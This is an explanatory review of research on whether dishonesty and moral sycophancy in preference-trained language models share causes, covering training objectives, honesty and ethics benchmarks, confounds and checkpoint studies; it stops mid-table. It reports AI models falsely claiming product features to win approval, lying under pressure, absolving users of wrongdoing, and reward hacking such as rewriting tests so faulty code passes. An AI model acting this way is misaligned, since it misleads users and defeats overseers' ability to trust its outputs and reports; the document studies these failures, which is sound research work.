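# Whether honesty failures and ethical failures share causes in preference-trained language models

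## What the two kinds of failure are and what a shared cause would mean

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text. Developers turn them into assistants partly through preference optimization, which trains a model to produce the responses that raters, or a model of raters, prefer. This training can make an assistant more helpful but also less truthful, and assistants that have gone through it often approve of conduct that most people condemn. Some researchers attribute both problems to the pursuit of approval from whoever scores the responses. Others have seen truthfulness and moral judgment change in opposite directions under the same training, with one improving while the other worsened.

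*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated an online shop in which an assistant helped customers choose among three products. A language model played the customers and supplied the feedback. The assistant had a table of eight features for each product, which the customers could not see. When one customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, an assistant trained on immediate customer feedback replied that options A and C qualified, though neither did. As training went on, customers' satisfaction ratings rose while the value they got from their purchases fell, eventually below what they would have got by buying nothing.

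A similar moral failure occurs when people ask for personal advice. In WYSU's *AI's a suck up* (2026), an NPR radio story, Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, described a user who kept someone waiting on a video call for half an hour for the fun of seeing them suffer. Some models called this hurtful, while others said the user was merely setting a boundary. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues behind the story, tested 11 models on more than 6,000 statements about deceptive, harmful or irresponsible conduct. Most replies took no explicit side. In those that did, about 1,400 for the typical model, models endorsed the user's action 47% of the time on average.

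### How preference training works

A model first learns from a large body of text. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate chosen example responses. Preference optimization follows, starting from comparisons in which a rater sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks the better one. Each comparison produces a triple of the prompt, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$.

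Comparisons are sparse, so developers fit a reward model, a second network that assigns a number $r(x,y)$ to any response. The standard link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards predict an even split between the two responses. A gap of 1 predicts that raters choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable. The fit is never perfect, and the reward model used in *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) agreed with raters on 69% of the comparisons left out of its training.

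The language model, which this literature calls the policy and writes as $\pi$, then trains to earn a high reward without straying too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement, so a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference. In some papers $\beta$ multiplies the reward instead, and a larger value has the opposite effect. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and small updates make high-scoring responses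 more likely. The objective has a known solution, in which the probability of each response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. In the ideal case, training therefore reweights responses that the reference model could already produce.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses that solution to skip the separate reward model. If the ideal policy is a reweighted reference, then the ratio between the two reveals the reward, up to a constant that cancels in any comparison. Putting the ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimize directly on the recorded choices:

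$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

None of these formulas contains a variable for truth or harm. Truth and harm affect training only when they change which response the rater picks, and a rater who cannot see the feature table cannot mark down a false claim about it. Raters can also influence a model before PPO or DPO begins. Li and colleagues, for example, first ran SFT on the winning responses from the same comparisons, which trained their models to imitate what raters liked.

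### Factual degradation

A model's statement is factually accurate if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model internally takes to be true. A model that repeats a misconception it has absorbed is therefore inaccurate but honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks presented as measures of honesty actually measure accuracy. Their test elicits a model's belief, then puts the model under pressure to say something else and checks for a contradiction. Larger models had more accurate beliefs in this test but were no more honest. One group of its prompts closely resembles the television shop example. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the assistant in these prompts as privately receiving facts and encouragement to give the user a false account. These prompts don't require eliciting a belief, because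 they already contain the facts.

A model's truthfulness score can fall for different reasons. The model may have lost knowledge, so it gets facts wrong even when nobody is pressuring it. It may be poorly calibrated, meaning its confidence does not match how often it is right. Or it may answer dishonestly, contradicting knowledge it still has.

Calibration can refer to the probabilities inside a model or to the certainty of its wording, and the two can differ. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and gets exactly 35 right. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer as fact, readers who trust the wording will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling argues that raters penalize hedging and so teach models to sound sure. The argument is philosophical, and the paper does not train a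 model to test it.

Experiments in the simulated shop can separate some of these changes. In *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up to the television study, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. When the table showed that the feature was absent, a Llama-3-8B model falsely claimed it was present in 11.8% of conversations before preference training and 67.9% after. Lost knowledge is a poor explanation for the increase, because the fact was in the prompt both times. When the table left the feature unspecified, claims that it was present rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. This is closer to a calibration failure, because the assistant claimed something it had no information about.

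Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. Training can shift these answers too, though, because they are still outputs. So the evidence for dishonesty is stronger when the fact is in the prompt than when researchers have to infer a belief.

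### Moral degradation

Moral judgment is whether the model correctly says which acts are wrong. Moral conduct is whether the model itself acts well, including whether it declines to help with harm. A model, like a person, can be good at one and bad at the other. Li and colleagues showed four small models 983 short descriptions of wrong acts and asked whether each was against human morality. On average, the models missed 56.8% of them before preference training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. The same training raised privacy leakage by 12% in a test where a user confides personal information, stresses that it is private, and a later prompt asks the model to reveal it. If keeping a confidence counts as conduct, judgment improved while conduct got worse. Li and colleagues warn, however, that ethical-seeming answers do not show that a model can detect wrongdoing.

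Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating the user against the facts or sound judgment. Early research looked mostly at stated beliefs that could be checked against a known answer, such as a user's claim that Nice is the capital of France. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to the user's self-image. In one of its examples, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. Human readers blamed the poster, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". A model can also flatter users by contradicting their stated beliefs, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model insists that they did not.

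Moral sycophancy is the narrower habit of telling users they did nothing wrong, whichever side of a conflict they describe. Researchers test for it by describing the same dispute from each party's point of view and asking the model for a verdict each time. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that siding with both parties requires inconsistent moral judgments, though this holds only when somebody was at fault. If neither party did wrong, the model is correct to clear both, so the rate at which it does so is hard to interpret without a comparison.

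*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave one model four personas that differed in how sycophantic they were. The most sycophantic persona absolved both sides in 62.73% of 1,591 disputes, compared with 19.42% for the persona meant to be objective. All four scored about the same on neutral knowledge questions, so the difference in verdicts did not come from a general loss of knowledge.

A morally sycophantic verdict is also dishonest if the model judges the user negatively and withholds that judgment. But the user's account may instead shape the judgment itself, so that the model has no other verdict to conceal. These cases cannot be distinguished from the verdict alone. Because the first is dishonest reporting about a moral subject, factual and moral failure are not cleanly separated even by definition.

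### Approval and reward hacking

Rater approval is the favourable reaction of the person or model that scores a response, as distinct from the response's quality. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic advice about 9% higher in quality than advice that challenged them. Those who discussed a real conflict of their own with the sycophantic assistant were also less willing to repair the conflict afterwards. The experiments varied the assistant's instructions, so they show that people approve of sycophancy, but not that training on this approval produced it.

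Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as $r^{\star}(x,y)$ and the reward used in training as $\tilde r(x,y)$. They say hacking occurs when optimization shifts probability towards responses that raise $\tilde r$ and lower $r^{\star}$. Approval-seeking fits this description when it raises approval but lowers quality, as in the shop, where satisfaction rose and the customer's real benefit fell. If raters approve of an answer because it is correct and useful, a model that seeks their approval is doing what the developers intended.

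Much reward hacking also doesn't involve anyone's approval. For example, a coding model can get a faulty program past an automatic check by rewriting the tests, without pleasing anyone. Whether sycophancy counts as a hack depends on what the reward was meant to measure. If raters like flattery, a reward model that scores it highly has measured their preferences correctly, and the mistake is treating those preferences as a measure of good advice.

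### Four senses of "shared cause"

To ask whether honesty failures and ethical failures share a cause is to ask at least four questions, which call for different experiments.

- Both failures may come from the same training examples. Removing or relabelling those examples should then reduce both. Data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a change in behaviour, is one way to look for them.
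- The failures may benefit from the same term in the reward. A reward model that gives extra credit for agreeing with the user would favour false agreement and undeserved absolution alike, and penalizing agreement should reduce both.
- The finished model may produce both failures with the same internal parts. Researchers can look for this by steering (adding a fixed vector to the model's activations) or by ablation (removing a component) and then watching both behaviours.
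- Training may instil only one failure, which then generalizes into the other. The best-known case of such spreading is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

The same pair of failures can share one kind of cause but not another. Suppose that a company trains an assistant on two batches of comparisons with no examples in common. In the sales batch, raters prefer replies saying that the product has the feature the user wants. In the advice batch, they prefer replies saying that the user did nothing wrong. The reward model may learn a single rule from both batches, which is to reward replies that tell users what they hoped to hear. The two failures then share a term in the reward but no training data.

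A single training comparison can also encourage both kinds of failure without the two sharing a cause. Suppose a user wants to paste a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the preferred response invents a regulation that permits this and then explains how to do it. This comparison encourages both a falsehood and help with forgery. But the reward model may reward the confident detail and the compliance separately, in which case a penalty on unsupported claims would not discourage the forgery instructions.

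Generalization is easy to mistake for shared data. If the company trains only on the sales batch and the assistant starts excusing cruelty as well, deleting the sales comparisons would remove both failures. The same would happen if those comparisons had contained bad moral advice, so telling the two situations apart requires inspecting the examples as well as testing what happens when they are deleted. Shared internal parts are even weaker evidence of a shared cause, because a component that produces warm, assured prose could contribute to a false sales pitch, an excuse for cruelty, and a good answer about gardening.

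Optimization pressure is too general to count as a shared cause. Weakening the KL penalty lets training amplify whatever the reward favours, so in a loose sense this pressure is a cause of every failure that preference optimization worsens. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, observe that it amplifies biases but does not create them; the source has to lie in the learned reward. A useful claim of shared cause must therefore specify the examples, the reward term, the internal parts of the model or the path of generalization that the failures have in common.

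### The main positions

In their survey, Wang and colleagues give the broadest version of the view that there is one common cause, optimization for approval. They treat sycophancy, fabricated reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as different strategies for exploiting the same gap between $r^{\star}$ and $\tilde r$. This view is appealingly simple and fits the television shop case well. But such a gap exists wherever training uses an imperfect measure, which is nearly everywhere, so two failures can both exploit it and have nothing more specific in common.

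Li and colleagues' results favour separate causes. The training that improved their models' recognition of wrong acts also reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 25% on average. They suggest that moral recognition improved because it was the quality best aligned with their preference data, which raters had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. A single cause that worsens both accuracy and moral recognition cannot produce this pattern. However, the comparison covers only accuracy and judgment, two of the distinctions drawn above, in models of at most 7 billion parameters. It does not show whether dishonest reporting and moral sycophancy rise together.

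*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured factual, opinion and social sycophancy at successive training checkpoints of three open models. By the end of SFT, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference optimization. This complicates the approval explanation because it counts against the preference stage as the main source of sycophancy. A common cause is still possible because the examples that models imitate during SFT may themselves reflect what somebody found pleasing.

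On another view, the real division is between failures that please the user and failures that don't, whether they concern facts or ethics. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy by whether a response endorses the user's stance, a measure designed to ignore accuracy and morality. They set aside competency failures, the errors a model makes even when the user has signalled no opinion. If this distinction is extended to morals, agreeing with a user's false claim and excusing the user's cruelty belong together because both please the user. Forgetting a fact and failing to recognize wrongdoing in a story about strangers belong in the other group.

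Even the failures in the first group may not share a single cause. Cheng and colleagues found Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash the least socially sycophantic of the models they tested, while an earlier benchmark built on factual questions had ranked it the most sycophantic. Different tests and comparison models could explain some of that reversal, but a single tendency to please should have produced more similar rankings.

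The positions lead to different predictions about what would happen if developers trained a model to stop endorsing users' false factual claims and changed nothing else. If approval-seeking is the common cause, moral conduct should improve along with honesty. If honesty failures and ethical failures have separate causes, moral conduct should not change. If the causes differ instead between failures that please users and failures that don't, the model should stop excusing its users but still miss wrongs in which no user has a stake.

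## Measuring honesty and ethics separately

Researchers need separate honesty and ethics scores that can change independently to find out whether a model that stops making false claims also starts behaving better. The common measures are only partly independent. For example, if training only makes a model decline to answer more often, its scores for truthfulness, honesty and harmlessness can all improve.

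### Factual accuracy and honesty

The best-known test of accuracy is *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and superstition. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the answer that you would have seven years of bad luck. Wrong answers of this kind count against a model's accuracy but not against its honesty.

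An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect score by replying "No comment" to everything. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. Their best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A human participant with internet access scored 94% and 87%. Without the informativeness score, a change in truthfulness after training is hard to interpret, because the model may only be giving noncommittal answers more or less often.

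Researchers can also run TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test, using the probabilities that a model assigns to prepared answers. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the original version without seeing the question. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, now recommend a version with only two options, partly because a model can't pick the odd one out. Some cues remain in that version. *Judging by the cover* describes a basic statistical model that separates its true answers from its false ones without the question, using six surface features such as length and the number of negations. Training that changes which style of sentence a model favours could therefore change its score without changing its knowledge.

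MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, compares a model's answers with each other. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The researchers give the model this prompt first. For most examples, they then ask about the proposition separately three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the proposition has a yes-or-no answer. If the replies are consistent, they count as the model's belief $B$. A second language model extracts the statement $S$ from the model's response to the first prompt, and the example counts as a lie if $S \neq B$. Only a separate accuracy score compares $B$ with the facts.

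By this measure, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of examples and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. MASK covers only explicit falsehoods, so it doesn't count misleading omissions as lies. One group of its prompts requests disinformation, which means it also overlaps with tests of conduct. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) quotes a prompt of this sort, which requests a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests will probably lie less on such prompts, even if it's no more honest anywhere else. Separate results for each group of prompts would reveal this.

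The Bullshit Index of Liang and colleagues measures whether a model's claims depend on its beliefs at all. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. For each statement, the belief $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the statement being true in a multiple-choice question, and the claim $y$ is 1 if the model says it is true and 0 if it says it is false. The index is one minus the size of the correlation between them:

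$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief in the statements the model labels true, $\mu_0$ is the average belief in those it labels false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it labels true.

Suppose a model holds beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 in four statements, and calls them true, true, false and false. Then $\mu_1$ is 0.85, $\mu_0$ is 0.15, $\sigma_p$ is about 0.354 and $q$ is 0.5:

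$$r = \frac{0.85-0.15}{0.354}\times 0.5 \approx 0.990, \qquad \mathrm{BI} \approx 0.01$$

Now suppose that training leaves the beliefs as they were, but the model starts calling the 0.2 statement true. The average belief behind a claim of "true" falls to 0.633, the only remaining "false" has a belief of 0.1, and $q$ rises to 0.75:

$$r = \frac{0.633-0.1}{0.354}\times 0.433 \approx 0.653, \qquad \mathrm{BI} \approx 0.35$$

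The index would also be 0.35 if the model had instead started calling the 0.8 statement false, so it does not distinguish overclaiming from excessive denial. If the model reversed all four claims, $r$ would be −0.99 and the index would return to 0.01. A systematic liar therefore gets the same score as an honest model, and only the sign of $r$ distinguishes them. If the model called every statement true, there would be no $\mu_0$ and the index would be undefined, even though a sales assistant that says yes to everything is the clearest example of the behaviour the index should detect.

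In the simulated shop, the index rose by 0.285 after preference training. The index was less useful on a broader set of scenarios, where GPT-4o already scored 0.987 out of 1. Liang and colleagues kept only scenarios in which the assistant held unfavourable information. If a model's beliefs hardly vary across such scenarios, its claims will correlate weakly with those beliefs even when it is honest. The paper also lists a correlation of −0.13 for GPT-4o, which would give an index of 0.87, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

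### Moral judgment and conduct

Many researchers measure moral judgment with the ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. In its commonsense items, a narrator describes something they did, and the model has to say whether they clearly should not have done it. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have had a good reason. Each writer of the short items wrote one story about a clearly wrong act and one about an act that was not clearly wrong. The longer items come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

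These filters make the answers reliable, but they also limit the test to uncontroversial cases. The labels come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of them. A high score can also reflect superficial cues. RoBERTa-large, an older language model that the researchers trained on the dataset, got 90.4% of the ordinary commonsense items right but only 63.4% of a harder set designed to contain fewer such cues. A model taking the test only labels other people's acts, so the score measures its judgment but not its own behavior.

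Tests of conduct usually consist of harmful requests, with a second model rating how harmful the replies are. A low rating does not necessarily mean that the model refused. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, researchers took two models that readily complied with harmful requests and trained them against probes, small classifiers that detect harmfulness in a model's internal activations. When the researchers kept updating the probes, ratings on StrongREJECT, a common scale of harmfulness, fell substantially, but at most 1% of the replies from the selected versions were explicit refusals. One model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" is a delicious dish, and many other replies were garbled. These replies are safer than real instructions, but they are poor evidence that the model has learned to refuse.

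Advice about personal conflicts tests conduct in a more ordinary setting. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measure four forms of social sycophancy. Three of these are validation (reassuring the user), indirectness (hedging instead of giving clear guidance) and framing (accepting the user's assumptions without question). For these three, the score on advice questions is the model's rate minus the rate in human replies to the same questions. Across 11 models and 3,027 general requests for advice, models validated the user in 72% of replies, and people did so in 22%. Comforting someone whose friend hasn't texted back is not a moral failure, so Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be at fault.

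The fourth form is moral sycophancy, which is harder to measure. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues simply counted how often models cleared a poster whom the forum had blamed, and the average was 42%. A model could give such a verdict to please the user, but also because it had different norms or had misunderstood the story. The newer test instead uses both parties' accounts of 1,591 disputes in which the forum had sided with the poster. If $a(p)$ is 1 when the model answers "not at fault" to account $p$ and 0 otherwise, the score over $N$ disputes is

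$$S_{\text{moral}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(p_i)\,a(p_i')$$

where $p_i$ and $p_i'$ are the two accounts of the same dispute. Models cleared both sides in 48% of disputes on average, from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B.

This design removes most of the ambiguity about norms, but it doesn't rule out a general tendency to be lenient. A model that ignored the stories and answered "not at fault" at random 70% of the time would clear both sides in 49% of disputes, almost exactly the average that Cheng and colleagues found. It would also blame both sides in 9% of disputes, so publishing how often models blame both sides would help identify such a model.

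Some evidence suggests that leniency matters. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the accounts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the dispute, GPT-4o's rate of double acquittals fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 67% to 68%. GPT-4o's rate of reassuring language towards both sides fell much further, from 69% to 29%. Much of what the test counts as moral sycophancy may therefore be a tendency to side with whoever's account the model reads, whether or not that person is the user.

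Another weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the second account of each dispute by rewriting the original post. If the rewrite removes the detail that made the other party guilty, a model can correctly clear both. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Results also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* reports that a 2026 DeepSeek model cleared both sides in 82.3% of disputes through the developer programming interface, but in 43% through the public chat website.

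### Confounds that create or hide a common cause

If training makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, the model will more often confirm that a television has a feature it lacks and agree that a user was right to read their partner's messages. It will also do better when asked whether theft is wrong. Its honesty and conduct will seem to have declined while its judgment improved, though all three changes come from the same tendency to say yes. A list that contains only wrong acts, such as the one Li and colleagues used, cannot separate better judgment from this tendency. Researchers can guard against the problem by mixing right and wrong acts, as ETHICS does, and by reversing some questions so that "yes" becomes the wrong answer.

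A model's ignorance can make it look more or less dishonest than it is, depending on the measure. Imagine a model that knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions but misstates 20 of them under pressure. It also gets the 20 it doesn't know wrong, so it gives 40 false answers in total. Further training then makes it forget 20 answers, and it misstates 15 of the 60 it still knows. The number of false answers rises to 55, which looks like growing dishonesty. But the lie rate on MASK would fall from 20% to 15% of all questions, because MASK doesn't count a false answer as a lie when the model has no stable belief about the question. The model misstates a quarter of the answers it knows both before and after the further training.

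The usual remedy is a filter that keeps only questions the model can answer when it isn't under pressure. Ren and colleagues tried a looser version, which removed examples where the model had no consistent belief but kept those where its belief was consistent and wrong. Without a filter, Llama-3.2-1B looks twice as honest as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a lie rate of 13.1%, but its accuracy is 23.0%, compared with 82.2% for Claude. With the filter, larger models still tended to lie more, though the relationship was weaker, and it disappeared when a single lie in ten attempts counted as lying. Researchers comparing one model before and after training should keep only the questions it could answer at both points, because otherwise forgetting would change which questions are in the test.

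Refusals can make unrelated failures appear to improve together. TruthfulQA counts a refusal as truthful, MASK does not count it as a lie, and a test of harmful requests counts it as a success. On ETHICS, a reply without a verdict is normally an error. Training a model to refuse more would therefore make its honesty and conduct seem better and its moral judgment seem worse. The two-sided test in ELEPHANT has a similar problem because it counts only explicit verdicts. Two versions of Llama-3-8B that Cheng and colleagues had trained to be less sycophantic scored a perfect zero, but they gave neither verdict on most prompts. The safest approach is to report non-answers separately.

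Random errors by an AI judge can hide a real connection between honesty and conduct. The automatic labels in MASK agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. If the judge mislabels 13.6% of lies and the same share of honest answers, a true fall in lying from 50% to 40% will be measured as a fall from 50% to 42.7%. Systematic errors can create a false connection. If one judge grades both honesty and conduct and favours a cool, formal tone, a change of tone will move both scores. Checks against human labels help only if people agree with each other. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify misleading rhetoric such as vague qualifiers, agreement was barely above chance, at 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time, but a slim majority is a weak standard. ELEPHANT's human annotators agreed much more closely, and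 replacing its GPT-4o judge with other models gave similar scores.

Floor effects occur when a score is already so low that it has little room to fall. The standard Llama-3-8B scores 0.09 for harmfulness on direct requests, so honesty training could hardly lower the score even if dishonesty and harmful compliance had the same cause. Removing the model's ability to refuse raises the score to 0.76, which leaves room for change in either direction. Early multiple-choice results on TruthfulQA had the same problem. No model did significantly better than guessing, so further damage to accuracy would have been hard to detect.

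The table lists what each measure isolates when researchers control for these confounds, and how it treats a reply that gives no answer.

| Measure | Failure it isolates | Treatment of a non-answer |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, with informativeness | Asserting common misconceptions | Truthful but uninformative |
| MASK, without examples that lack a belief | Contradicting a belief under pressure | Evasion, not a lie |
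| Bullshit Index, with the sign of $r$ | Making claims that don't depend on beliefs | No value, since the formula needs a claim |
| ETHICS commonsense items | Failing to recognize clear wrongs | Usually an error |
| Harmful-request scores | Giving usable help with harm | Success |
| ELEPHANT validation, indirectness and framing | Treating the user more gently than people do | Possibly indirectness |
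| ELEPHANT two-sided test | Clearing both parties to a dispute | Not sycophantic, unless researchers exclude the pair |

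## Which training stage moves each failure

An assistant may flatter its users because it copied flattering examples during SFT, or because raters preferred flattering responses during preference optimization. If developers save a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after each stage, researchers can partly separate these causes by running the same tests on every checkpoint and seeing when the scores change. A failure that is fully present before preference optimization starts cannot come from that stage.

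Li and colleagues published the first systematic comparison of this kind at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used four base models, which have only learned to continue text. Three were different sizes of Pythia, an open family of research models, and the fourth was Meta's Llama-7B. The training data was about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) collection. The researchers first trained each model with SFT on the preferred response in each comparison, then trained one copy of the result with PPO and another with DPO. Any change from that shared starting point therefore comes from the preference stage.

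Every model lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, by 25% on average, and most of the drop occurred during SFT. The models also came to agree with more stereotypes, again mostly during SFT. Across 1,152 prejudiced statements about 24 demographic groups, the share they said they agreed with rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8. Recognition of wrong acts improved during SFT and improved further during PPO and DPO. Leaks of information that the prompt had marked as private rose mainly during PPO and DPO.

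The two stages can have opposite effects on toxicity, meaning rude or hateful wording, even when they use the same data. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell by about as much after PPO or DPO. A toxicity detector gave high scores to 5.7% of the winning responses and 8.6% of the losing ones. SFT teaches a model to reproduce the winning responses, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO teach it how winning responses differ from losing ones. A flaw that is common in both winning and losing responses can therefore grow during SFT even if raters slightly dislike it.

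The truthfulness test asked models to repeat the correct option out of four or five, so if training made them more likely to paraphrase, their scores would fall without their knowing less. Before training, the models repeated one of the options between 91.8% and 100% of the time, but the paper doesn't give this rate for the trained models. In a sample answer from the paper's appendix, the model writes the number of one option followed by the text of another. The 25% fall in truthfulness appears to be a proportion of the original accuracy, like the 31% improvement that the paper reports for ethics. A model that began at 28%, for example, would have ended at 21%, which is within the 20% to 25% expected from guessing.

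### Did moral judgment really improve?

The improvement in recognizing wrong acts is the main evidence here for separate causes. But the test used only wrong acts, taken from the short commonsense items in ETHICS, and counted only "no" as an error. A model could therefore improve its score just by answering "yes" more often.

Training may have made the models more likely to say "yes" regardless of the question. In an example from the appendix, a narrator describes squinting at another student's exam, and the prompt asks whether the action is morally wrong. Both this prompt and the stereotype prompts end with "Between Yes and No, I choose". Before training, all four models answered yes or no every time, so their average miss rate of 56.8% means that they said "yes" to 43.2% of the wrong acts. The trained models missed about 39%, so if they kept to the format, they said "yes" to about 61%.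 A model that ignored the act and answered "yes" at random, 43% of the time before training and 61% after, would get the same scores without learning anything about morality. It would also agree with more stereotypes after training.

The rise in agreement with stereotypes is more than enough to explain the gain. Going from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies the odds of a "yes" by six, from 2:3 to 4:1. If the same shift had applied to the ethics prompts, "yes" answers would have risen from 43% to 82%, and the miss rate would have fallen to 18%, less than half of what Li and colleagues measured. Either the tendency to say "yes" was weaker on moral questions or something offset it. Sycophancy, which they suggest as the reason for the stereotype result, may have done so. The ethics items are in the first person, and a model trained to agree with users might be less likely to tell the narrator that they did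 wrong.

This argument concerns what the test can show and doesn't rule out some moral learning. Agreement with stereotypes rose mostly at SFT, while the ethics score kept improving afterwards, so a single shift towards "yes" does not fully explain both. A model could also have learned something about wrongdoing from the part of the HH data that compares responses by how harmful they are. In the cheating example, the model answered "Yes. You are cheating", but such reasons are weak evidence because the model gives them after committing to an answer. When a different version of the prompt said that unethical acts can be acceptable, the sample answer was "no", with the equally fluent explanation that the narrator had not been able to see the exam.

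Adding acceptable acts and reversing the question would show whether the model judges better or just says "yes" more often. Let $h$ be the share of wrong acts that a model calls wrong, and $f$ the share of acceptable acts that it calls wrong. The difference $h - f$ measures how well the model tells them apart. If $h$ and $f$ both rise from 43% to 61%, the difference stays at zero and the model is no better at telling them apart. If $f$ stays at 43% while $h$ rises, the difference grows to 18 points and the model has improved. If the prompt instead asked whether a wrong act is acceptable, better judgment would produce more "no" answers, while a stronger yes habit would produce more errors.

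Without these controls, the results show that scores for truthfulness and keeping confidences fell, but not that moral judgment improved. The apparent split between honesty and ethics is therefore weak evidence that they have separate causes. It isn't evidence for a common cause either, because a habit of saying "yes" cannot explain worse answers to multiple-choice questions.

### Sycophancy from one checkpoint to the next

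Yang and colleagues followed three newer model families whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B, and Tülu 3 8B, which starts from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base model. They tested sycophancy about facts, opinions and personal conduct.

For facts, the researchers asked the model a question in mathematics or medicine, then pushed for a different answer with rebuttals ranging from a plain objection to a fabricated citation. They counted how often a correct answer turned into a wrong one. For opinions, a user described their beliefs and asked the model to choose between two positions, so a neutral model would side with the user 50% of the time. For conduct, they used ELEPHANT, including its posts from people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault.

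The table shows the percentages at each stage. The preference stage was DPO, or a close variant for SmolLM3. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which typically scores answers with automatic checks. SmolLM3's developers instead merged two checkpoints into the final model. The validation scores cover only coherent, relevant replies.

| Measure | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference stage | Final |
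|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
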